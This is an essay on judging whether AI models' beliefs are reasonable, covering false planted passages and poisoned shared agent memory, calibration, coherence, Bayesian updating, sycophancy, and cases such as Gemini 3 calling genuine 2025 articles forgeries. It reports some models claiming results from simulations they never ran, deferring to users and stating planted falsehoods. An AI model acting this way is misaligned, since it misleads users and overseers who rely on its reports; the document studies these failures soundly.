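*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) studied how instructions affect the choice. It asked six models about news events, first with no document and then with a short passage that contained the true answer, a planted false answer or too little information to answer. One instruction told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and to give the answer it believed correct. Another told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. The table shows how often two of the models gave the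 planted answer.

| Model | Events | "Give the answer you believe" | "Check the passage, then answer from it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Before the cutoff | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | After the cutoff | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | Before the cutoff | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| o4-mini | After the cutoff | 80.5% | 94.2% |

It is mostly reasonable for a model to believe a passage about events after its cutoff. The models could answer at most 10 per cent of these questions unaided, and the passages read like ordinary news reports. A person who had been out of the country and read one such report would believe it too.

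The results for earlier events are harder to excuse. GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422 of 1,825 questions about them on its own. It was told to give the answer it believed, yet it must have given the planted answer to at least a quarter of the questions it could answer, even if it also did so for every question it could not. The second instruction made this much worse, but it also told the model to answer from the passage, so those answers are weaker evidence of what the model believed. The checking didn't protect true information either. With a true passage, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3 to 62.5 per cent, almost entirely because it declined to answer. Warning the models that passages might be misleading and telling them to put their own knowledge first worked better. This restored 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the correct answers they had lost, with hardly any effect on their use of true passages.

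*Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on their memory when a conflicting passage was less plausible, as they should. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which very plausible false passages cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent on tasks that required it to answer from memory. The task matters because a user who asks what a document says wants the document's answer, right or wrong, and a model can give that answer without believing it.

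In some systems, several AI agents share a written memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested agents whose only source was this memory. When it contained one false entry and nothing to contradict it, they stated the falsehood as fact in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. When it also contained a true entry, they gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of cases, but this rose to 42 per cent when there were three or more false entries. Going with the majority is sensible only if different agents found the entries independently rather than copying one another, and an agent can't tell which happened if it can't see where the entries came from.

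### The model's own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) begins with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says it's tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees. When asked again what is on the menu, it answers cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues think this can happen because the model treats its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu.

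Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert will learn, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It opens box 1 at random, treats this choice like one of the expert's, and becomes certain of finding the prize:

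P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1.

The right answer is a half, because a random choice reveals nothing about where the prize is. Statisticians write "do" for an action that somebody sets from outside, whatever the usual causes of that action would have produced:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a *self-delusion*, and it can persist even when the results are bad. In another example, the expert repeatedly plays one of five slot machines, choosing the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best machine pays out on 75 per cent of plays and the others on 25 per cent. Suppose a model imitating the expert plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the model counts its own choice as the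 expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). Playing machine 3 and losing therefore doubles the odds in its favour. In one simulated run, the model played this machine on 19 of 20 turns, although it was not the best and paid out only five times.

A language model can make the same error because its context contains its own words as well as the user's. In its training text, someone who stated a birthday usually knew it. If the model guesses that a person was born on 15 June and is then asked for their star sign, it may confidently answer "Gemini", as though the date had come from someone who knew it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when other information in the context settles the matter, for example if the chatbot has the menu. The effect is most dangerous when the model knows little and can't find out more. They propose training the model on conversations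 in which it makes its own choices and an expert then shows what the right choice would have been.

Long conversations can make the problem worse. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) examined how models respond to users with delusional beliefs as the conversation gets longer. Some models adopted the worldview built up in earlier exchanges, while safer ones assessed those exchanges and could admit their own past mistakes when redirecting the user.

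Some of a model's own statements should count as evidence, but a statement should give no more support than whatever the model based it on, so repeating a guess adds nothing. A model that has worked out a sum line by line has good reason to rely on the earlier lines, just as a person relies on her notes, and each correct line is as well supported as the lines before it. If a model writes a program and runs it, by contrast, the result is new evidence, because it depends partly on the world outside the model.

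In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, the philosopher Andreea Esanu (2024) connects self-delusion with Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. In her example, an expert calls the fire brigade only when there is a fire, and the brigade puts it out. A model that copies the call without the expert's reason will conclude that a fire has been put out even if there never was one. She thinks the model can't detect its mistake because it learned only the call and not the reason that made it correct. This fits the case of the unseen birthday, where the model imitates people who had a reason to name a date.

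Another of her examples is less convincing. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, could produce a reading list that named Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book about him by Saul Kripke. Esanu's explanation is that the model had run out of authors and took its own earlier entries as evidence about who wrote the next title. But the model may instead have learned a strong association between the name and the title. A tester could decide between these explanations by starting a fresh conversation and asking who wrote the book. If the model still answers Wittgenstein, its earlier entries were not the cause.

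Esanu also warns that models may drift away from human language and from the world if developers keep training them on model-written text. She calls this a weak form of solipsism. Ortega and colleagues made the more limited point that retraining a model on its own output would confirm its biases. How far this goes depends on how much human text developers keep in the mixture and how well they filter the rest. But training on model-written text weakens the case for treating training text as testimony. If a model invents a birthday, websites copy it, and the next model learns it from a hundred pages, those pages will look like independent sources even though nobody checked the date.

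## Calibration, coherence and updating as tests

To apply an evidential standard, an evaluator has to judge what evidence a model had and how strongly that evidence supported a claim. Three other tests rely mainly on the model's own probabilities and require no comparison with other believers. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Coherence compares the probabilities it gives to related claims. Updating compares its confidence before and after it receives new evidence.

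### Two measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if, for instance, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. To test this, an evaluator needs a set of questions with known answers, the model's answers, and its confidence in each one. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 89 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent. In each bin, she finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average gap over all bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

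expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) · |share right − average confidence|,

where n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the number in all bins together.

The *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the model's confidence in an answer, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and a model that claims 50 per cent confidence in everything scores 0.25.

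Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 60 of them are right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, which gives (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33. The model would have scored better by saying 50 per cent every time. If it had said 60 per cent, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.24.

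A model's calibration error can be zero even when its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 answers right and assigns 60 per cent confidence to each has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. A second model might give the same answers but assign 100 per cent confidence to the right ones and 0 per cent to the wrong ones. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is 0, because the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

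### Why calibration cannot condemn one belief

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95 per cent confidence, about 50 of them will be wrong. If all 1,000 were right, the model would be *under*confident. So if one of the 50 errors is about the year a bridge opened, that error doesn't count against the model's calibration. Calibration would be the same whether the false belief had support as good as the 950 true ones had, or had no support at all and the model was a little too cautious elsewhere.

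Scoring the one answer separately doesn't show whether the error was reasonable. At 95 per cent confidence, its Brier score is 0.95², or about 0.90, whether the model relied on a misprint in a good encyclopedia or made the year up. A single error shows that the model is miscalibrated only if its confidence was exactly 100 per cent.

Calibration is therefore a property of a set of beliefs, and someone has to choose the set. If the model in the wrong-dose example assigned 90 per cent confidence to every answer, it would be calibrated over the whole test but badly overconfident about rare drugs.

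### How well calibrated are current models?

Results for the same models vary greatly with the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article about a benchmark of very hard questions, gives February 2026 figures from the company Scale AI. The table compares two models that appear in both.

| Model | Questions | Right answers | Calibration error |
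|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.4% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ConfidenceBench | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 45.9% | 50 points |

The two benchmarks may calculate the error differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. On the harder questions, the models' accuracy fell much further than their confidence did. A hospital that read only the first figure for each model would badly underestimate how overconfident the model could be on difficult cases.

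Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. The article reports an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If so, a perfectly calibrated model that claimed 95 per cent confidence would be marked correct on only about 67 per cent of those questions, and evaluators would record a calibration error of about 28 percentage points. The benchmark's team partially replicated the finding.

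Accuracy and calibration can also vary separately. On *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered about 69 per cent of the questions correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was about twice Claude's (0.198 compared with 0.096). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, so it would have scored better by claiming 50 per cent confidence in every answer. A human tester had the lowest calibration error.

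Averaging calibration error over all confidence levels can hide the error at the highest level, which matters most for judging confident mistakes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on a task about filling gaps in proofs. At the highest of five confidence levels, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini's was 0.12. On this task, a user could rely on GPT-5.2's highest level of confidence but would need to be more careful with Gemini's.

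High confidence was much less reliable in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), a study of models that answer questions as agents. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its average confidence in these was 98.5 per cent, but only 82.9 per cent were right. About 21 answers were wrong, when its stated confidence implied about two. This is good evidence that the model was overconfident. But the figures don't show which of the 21 errors it should have avoided, and its confidence scores give little help because they were similar for almost all its answers.

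### Dutch books

Coherence can be tested without knowing any right answers. The evaluator asks for the probabilities of claims that are logically connected and checks whether they obey the laws of probability. For a claim X and its negation, a simple measure is

|P(X) + P(not X) − 1|,

which is zero if the two probabilities are coherent.

The traditional argument for coherence, which Frank Ramsey set out in 1926, is about betting. It assumes that if you have a credence of 0.6 in something, you regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If the outcomes are wins for the two teams in a cup final, the agent will pay a total of $1.10 for one ticket on each team and collect exactly $1 whoever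 wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a *Dutch book*. An agent is vulnerable to one if and only if its credences break the laws of probability.

A Dutch book shows that something is wrong with a set of credences, but not which of them to change. The agent may be too confident in the first team, in the second, or in both.

A coherent set of beliefs can also be wholly false. Someone might be certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that the federal parliament sits there, and that the prime minister's main office is there too, giving Canberra a probability of 0 in each case. Her probabilities add up to 1 and her beliefs support one another, so nobody could construct a Dutch book against her, but anyone who looked up the answers could still win bets against her. A carefully worked-out conspiracy theory may even be more coherent than the beliefs of a well-informed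 person, who has learned from many sources that don't quite agree.

### Must next-word predictors be incoherent?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce answers makes incoherence unavoidable. Suppose A and B are two of several candidates in an election, and a model gives some probability to each of three sets of figures for their chances of winning.

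| Figures | Probability of giving them | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third set | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each set is coherent, since the chances of A and B add up to the chance of "A or B". Suppose someone asks about A, B and "A or B" in separate conversations, and the model always outputs its most probable answer. That answer is 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, both from the first set. But the chance of "A or B" is 30 per cent in both the second and third sets, which together have a probability of 0.6, so the model outputs 30 per cent. These outputs imply that A or B is less likely to win than B alone.

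If the model bets at these prices on tickets that pay $100, it will buy A for $30 and B for $40, and sell "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If either candidate wins, it collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on another, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would normally use the weighted averages in the last row, which are coherent, instead of choosing the most probable answer. Choosing answers at random according to their probabilities is worse, because the model may then give different figures for the same candidate.

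Goldstein considers the reply that the problem need not arise within a single conversation. Once a model has given A a 30 per cent chance and B 40 per cent, both figures are in its context, and it can add them up. Filbry and colleagues tested this with questions about future events whose answers should obey rules of probability. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95 per cent than one of at least 90. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule they tested in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were incoherent in 3 of 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B's in 1.

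A model may be coherent within a conversation only because it keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones, though. It may give rain a 70 per cent chance and then correctly give dry weather 30 per cent, but give rain 50 per cent when asked the same question in a new conversation. Each conversation is coherent, but the evaluator still doesn't know the model's credence in rain. Goldstein suggests that each conversation might have its own agent, with its own beliefs. If so, an evaluator could hold an agent responsible for contradicting itself, but not for contradicting what the same model said in another conversation.

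Another reply is that a model could consider the three possible sets of figures, average them in its reasoning, and then be almost certain to say 21 per cent for A. Goldstein doubts that models will be this certain of which figure to state, because training encourages them to spread their probability over many possible continuations. This doubt is more convincing for opinions copied from varied text than for calculations, where a capable model can be nearly certain of the next number. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden credence predicted most of the best models' answers to separate questions, which also suggests that incoherence can be small in practice. Goldstein's argument is a good reason not to assume that a model is coherent, but only measurement can show how incoherent it is.

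### A test of the probability axioms

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured incoherence in two systems in September 2026. They tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that they ran without reasoning. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. In 100 of the items, the systems had to decide whether one passage implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it was correct and whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. They measured Qwen's probabilities both from its tokens and by asking it to state them.

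| System | Average distance of the two probabilities from a total of 1 | Leaned "yes" to both | Leaned "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |

Qwen tended to reject both a claim and its negation when the researchers used its token probabilities, but more often accepted both when they used the probabilities it stated. Li and colleagues say that some of the incoherence therefore comes from the measurement method rather than the model's underlying judgement. An evaluator who used only token probabilities would have judged the same model much more harshly.

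Jev was the most coherent on this measure, but it did worse with more than two possibilities. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Random variation explains little of Jev's incoherence, since a coherent system that varied as much between repeated requests would have had totals only about 0.013 away from 1 on the pairs in the table. Sensitivity to wording may explain more. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing when there are only three labels, but Jev's probabilities for the two wordings differed by 0.060 on average.

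Coherence and calibration partly overlap in this experiment. Exactly one label in three is correct, so the probabilities a calibrated system gives to the labels must average one third. Jev's average was 0.380, which shows a bias towards accepting labels. Detecting this bias doesn't require knowing which labels are right. But a system could pass this check by giving every label a probability of one third, without having learned anything about the passages.

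### Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* gives the confidence that someone should have in a claim X after learning some evidence E:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))].

P(X) is the model's confidence in X before it receives evidence E, P(E | X) is the probability of E if X is true, and P(E | not X) is the probability of E if X is false. An evaluator asks the model for these three numbers, uses them to calculate P(X | E), and compares the result with the confidence in X that the model gives after receiving E.

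Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a city's old mayor is still in office. It then finds a news page saying that a successor has taken over. It thinks a search would return such a page with a probability of 0.60 if the mayor has changed, and only 0.01, through some mistake, if not. Its confidence in the old mayor should become

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.069 ≈ 0.13.

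If the model still reports 80 per cent, it has updated much too little. A second page of the same quality should reduce its confidence to about 0.25 per cent, provided the second site didn't copy the first.

This test is more informative about a single belief than the other two, because it gives a specific figure for how confident the model should be that the old mayor is still in office. But that figure depends on the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was. If the model assigns the same probability to finding the page whether or not the mayor had changed, then under Bayes' rule its confidence should stay at 90 per cent. Similarly, a woman who expects a famous man to hide his love for her will not count his silence as evidence against it. Both pass the test without revising their beliefs. To criticise them, an evaluator has to argue that they misjudged how likely the evidence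 was, which requires the kind of judgement about evidence that the test seemed to avoid.

### Do models follow the rule?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (July 2025) reported that, among models from five families that had only been through pretraining, larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found moderate correlations between large models' updates and the updates Bayes' rule prescribes in a game with prosecution and defence arguments. The models still deviated from the rule when told to follow it.

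The amount of reasoning a model can do makes a large difference. Filbry and colleagues had models identify proteins in an invented world with eight protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt gave all the relevant probabilities, so the models didn't need to know any biology. Without reasoning, every model ended up with at least 30 percentage points less confidence in the true answer than an ideal reasoner running its own experiments. With reasoning, current models came very close to the right probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal reasoner. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

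A harder version of the task had no exact formula for the answer and required a simulation. Models recognised this, but those that couldn't run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and its answers were close to ideal. An evaluator who tests a model without reasoning or tools may therefore be measuring those restrictions more than the model's handling of evidence.

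These tasks supply the likelihoods, so they mostly test calculation. The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions, in which they had to guess an animal using their own probability judgements. With reasoning, the models' updates were much more consistent, and Gemma's stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But a model can update consistently and still guess the wrong animal if, for example, it is wrong about which animals can swim.

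Agreement with Bayes' rule is sometimes too easy to be informative. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a study of how people update their beliefs, using GPT-4o and Claude, and concluded that both models did the task accurately despite significant deviations. However, 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite, meaning the models judged the evidence impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires complete confidence in the other hypothesis, whatever the model believed before. The "hypocrisy" in the title is that people who update this way disapprove of others who do. Claude gave a person who made such judgements the lowest possible fairness rating every time.

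### Deference and stubbornness

A user's opinion may be evidence, which can give a model good reason to change its answer. But a model may also change its answer just to agree with the user, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by asking models how likely certain outcomes were, such as a negotiation ending in a particular way, or people in a given country finding an action acceptable. Each model received some evidence alone, with a named third person's opinion, or with the same opinion from the user. If nothing is known about either person, their opinions should be about equally informative, so any extra movement towards the user's opinion is deference.

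This extra movement varied greatly between models. It was equivalent to going from 50 to 76 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and from 50 to about 52 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini's movement in response to the third person was larger than its extra movement for the user.

Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' answers with Bayes' rule. Some answers were already too high before the user agreed with them, and the user's opinion usually pushed these further from the right figure. Others were too low because the model had responded too little to the evidence, and the user's opinion usually brought these closer, which Atwell and colleagues consider an accident rather than better reasoning. An evaluator who looked only at average error could therefore miss both faults, because a model's underreaction to evidence and its deference to the user may offset each other.

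Their calculation works out what the model should believe from the evidence, without counting the user's opinion. If a user describes her symptoms and says she thinks she is having an allergic reaction, a sensible model should take her opinion into account, but this method could record the resulting change in its belief as an error. Comparing the user with a third person doesn't solve the problem when the user knows more.

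Training can make a model defer less to one person but more to another. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B further on answers consistent with Bayes' rule. The extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a third person's, fell by about 90 per cent. But the third person's opinion, which previously had almost no effect, now had a large one. The total movement towards the user's view, measured from the model's answers when it was shown no opinion, fell by only about a third.

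A model that never changes its answers would show no deference, so an evaluator should also test for refusal to revise. The Llama models that Slocum and colleagues trained on fabricated baking documents kept their false belief through several rounds of argument. Whether this was unreasonable depends on how good the arguments were and how much weight the 40,000 documents deserved. The evaluator has to make both judgements before Bayes' rule can combine them.

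### The objection from misleading prose

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, objects that a model with perfectly calibrated numbers can still mislead people. He imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets exactly 35 of them right. Its calibration error is zero. But it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so users who take it at its word will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Similarly, a doctor who is 60 per cent sure of a diagnosis should not tell the patient "You definitely have X", even if her 60 per cent judgements are right 60 per cent of the time.

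DeVilling blames the use of human ratings in training, and proposes that models should match the force of their language to the strength of their evidence. A model might state a fact plainly when it is over 90 per cent confident, add a qualification when it is between 60 and 80 per cent confident, and begin by saying it is uncertain when its confidence is below 60 per cent.

DeVilling is right that a probability hidden inside a model doesn't help a user who sees only the prose. That is a reason to measure the calibration of the prose too, using the same formula. Evaluators could show the answers to readers, ask how likely each one seems to be right, and use the readers' estimates as the model's confidence. If readers take "The answer is X" to mean 95 per cent, the calibration error in the trivia example is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. DeVilling says that better calibration metrics are not the solution,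 but this one would detect the fault he describes. He proposes dividing the confidence expressed in an answer by the strength of the evidence for it, and admits that the strength of the evidence is hard to measure.

Words are not always better than numbers. DeVilling prefers a weather forecaster who says "It might rain" when her confidence is low to one who gives a 60 per cent chance. But the number is more useful to someone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors, because "might" could mean anything from 5 to 60 per cent. Numbers are misleading when they are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed an average of 98.5 per cent confidence, which would have misled a user who asked how sure it was, as its prose would have too.

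*The Polite Liar* describes a model that is 60 per cent confident about who invented the steam engine but states without hedging that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712. The answer is true and 60 per cent may be a reasonable credence, so the only fault is that the wording conveys more confidence than the model has. Examples like this show why an evaluator should record a model's credence separately from how confident its language is. The paper is conceptual and has no new data, so it doesn't show how often current models overstate their confidence in this way.

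## Cases on which the standards disagree

The standards agree on most errors. If a model gives Lyon as the capital of France, it is wrong about something that informed people and other models get right, and almost nothing in its training data supports the claim. The choice of standard matters when no human has been in the model's position, or when it is unclear which part of a system holds the belief. Errors about the date, the latest news and the model itself raise both problems.

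### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. When he gave it articles and images from that year, Gemini accused him of making them with generative AI, argued that real Wikipedia entries were fakes, and cited small details in Google image search thumbnails as evidence of forgery. Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. When he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024, and that it apologised.

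One human comparison is someone who has had no news for a long time, such as a sailor returning from a year alone at sea. The headlines will surprise her, but she will believe the first newspaper she sees. This comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the sailor kept a calendar, while nothing in a model's parameters records how much time has passed since its training. A patient who wakes from a coma in a windowless room is a closer match. If a stranger hands him a newspaper dated a year after his accident, he may briefly suspect a joke, but he won't insist that it is still the day of the accident, because he knows he has been unconscious for some time.

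Developers spend months training and testing a model after they collect its text, and people then use it for months or years. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), published on a personal website, lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 19 May 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a gap of about 16 months. For GPT-5.5, the gap was under five months. A model with training data through 2024 should therefore expect to be answering questions in 2025 or later, even before anyone shows it an article. By the informed-human standard, Gemini's guess of 2024 was poor and insisting on it was unreasonable. However, Karpathy thought his early version of Gemini might have had out-of-date instructions. If those instructions gave a date in 2024, Gemini had some support for its answer.

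Other models also get the year wrong. The AI company Opper informally polled six models in *What year is it?*, and three answered "I don't know". GPT-5.4 answered 2026, citing the date in the material it had been given, while Claude answered 2025 and Gemini 2024. In another Opper poll, one model chose 2025 because developers typically deploy models for a year or more after their cutoff. Evans and colleagues count "I don't know" as more truthful than a false answer, so at least four of the other five models in the first poll did better than Gemini. But a poll of six models is weak evidence about whether "almost all" comparable systems would have avoided the mistake. The polls also don't show how the other models would have responded to Karpathy's evidence. To find out, evaluators would have to give them the same articles and images with search switched off.

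### Suspicion of forged evidence

Gemini had some grounds for suspicion. People try to trick models, image generators can produce convincing fakes, and without search, Gemini could learn about 2025 only from one person. Models also go through many artificial situations in training and testing. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Gemini 3 frequently mistakes ordinary requests as being tests. But being in a test is no reason to think the year is 2024, since a test run in 2025 still takes place in 2025.

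A rough calculation shows how much Karpathy's evidence should have counted. Suppose Gemini began with only a 20 per cent credence that the year was 2025 or later. Suppose also that a user would show it a convincing article from 2025 with a probability of 0.5 if the article was genuine and the year was 2025, but only 0.01 if the year was 2024 and he had to forge one. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of 2025 or later become

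(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.5 / 0.01) = 12.5.

Odds of 12.5 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 93 per cent, so a single article should have been nearly enough. Further articles from Karpathy would have added much less, because someone who has forged one will probably forge others. The search results were better evidence because they reached Gemini by a different route, which a user could not easily fake.

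Gemini's suspicion of forgery is easier to defend than its claim to have proof. The images were genuine search results, so the details it pointed to could not have been signs that Karpathy had faked them. They were like the smaller eyes that the man in Bortolotti and Zambra's example saw on the stranger in the mirror. A cautious person in Gemini's position could reasonably have asked for better evidence, but not claimed to know that the existing evidence was fake.

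### Which state was the belief about the date

In February 2026, another user reported that Gemini 3 Pro was still treating the present as hypothetical, even with search. When asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning suggested that news pages dated 2026 were satire or came from an alternate reality. When answering another question, it treated the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as evidence that it was being tested. The user still found its answers nearly always reasonable.

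*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar split. Its writer asked Gemini to help edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning put the real date in 2023 or 2024, treated the newsletter as fiction and doubted that GPT-5 existed. Google shows users a lightly summarised version of this reasoning, so the wording may not be the model's own.

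If the answers express what Gemini believed, it knew the year. If the reasoning expresses what it believed, it held a false belief despite contrary evidence in its instructions and several news reports, which would be unreasonable by the evidential standard and by comparison with informed people. The answers followed the search results, but that doesn't prove that Gemini believed those results. People can say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he exists. A tester could ask questions that depend on the current date without mentioning it, such as whether a passport with an expiry date in June 2025 is still valid. If the model applies the right date only when the question is about the news, it is probably going along with the search results without believing them.

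An apology doesn't settle the matter either. In a forum post called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user noticed that this earlier model had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When challenged, it said it had made a complete error, but then repeated the mistake by adding that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

A model may also have more than one internal state corresponding to "now". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the year models gave when asked for the current year with the year their grammar implied. To find the implied year, they gave models the beginning of a sentence, "In 1960 there", with different years in place of 1960, and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is" or "will"). The implied year is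 the first for which the past tense was less likely than the present or future.

In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average. In eight of them, it was one or two years too early, so a model's grammar can imply a present earlier than the end of its training text. The researchers then told small OLMo models what year it was. The table shows some results for one model they had trained to use a date in its instructions.

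| Year in the instructions | Year the model stated | Year its verbs implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

Across 351 target years, the model stated the correct year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. Larger models did better, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it had been told, and its verbs matched that year 53.3 per cent of the time. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited a model's parameters to change either the year it stated or the year its verbs implied, the other hardly changed.

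The two states therefore differ, and each guides some of what the model writes. Both meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition, but neither is uniform across tasks. The verb tenses might be only a habit, like writing last year's date on a cheque in January, which nobody would call a false belief about the year. Gemini's reasoning was more than a grammatical habit, because it contained arguments. The study didn't test Gemini, but it shows that telling a model the date can change what it says about the date without changing everything in the model that depends on the date.

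### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported the same day. Within hours, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said people might be confused by sensational headlines or social media misinformation. The AI search service Perplexity also denied it. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Marcus points out that accurate reports already existed when *Wired* asked.

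CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, quotes *Wired*'s judgement that the wrong answers were "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. When it put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The model was unlikely to have been retrained in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistency about when to search. It argued that failing to search for the answer to a simple news question is a "product defect" when a company advertises live search.

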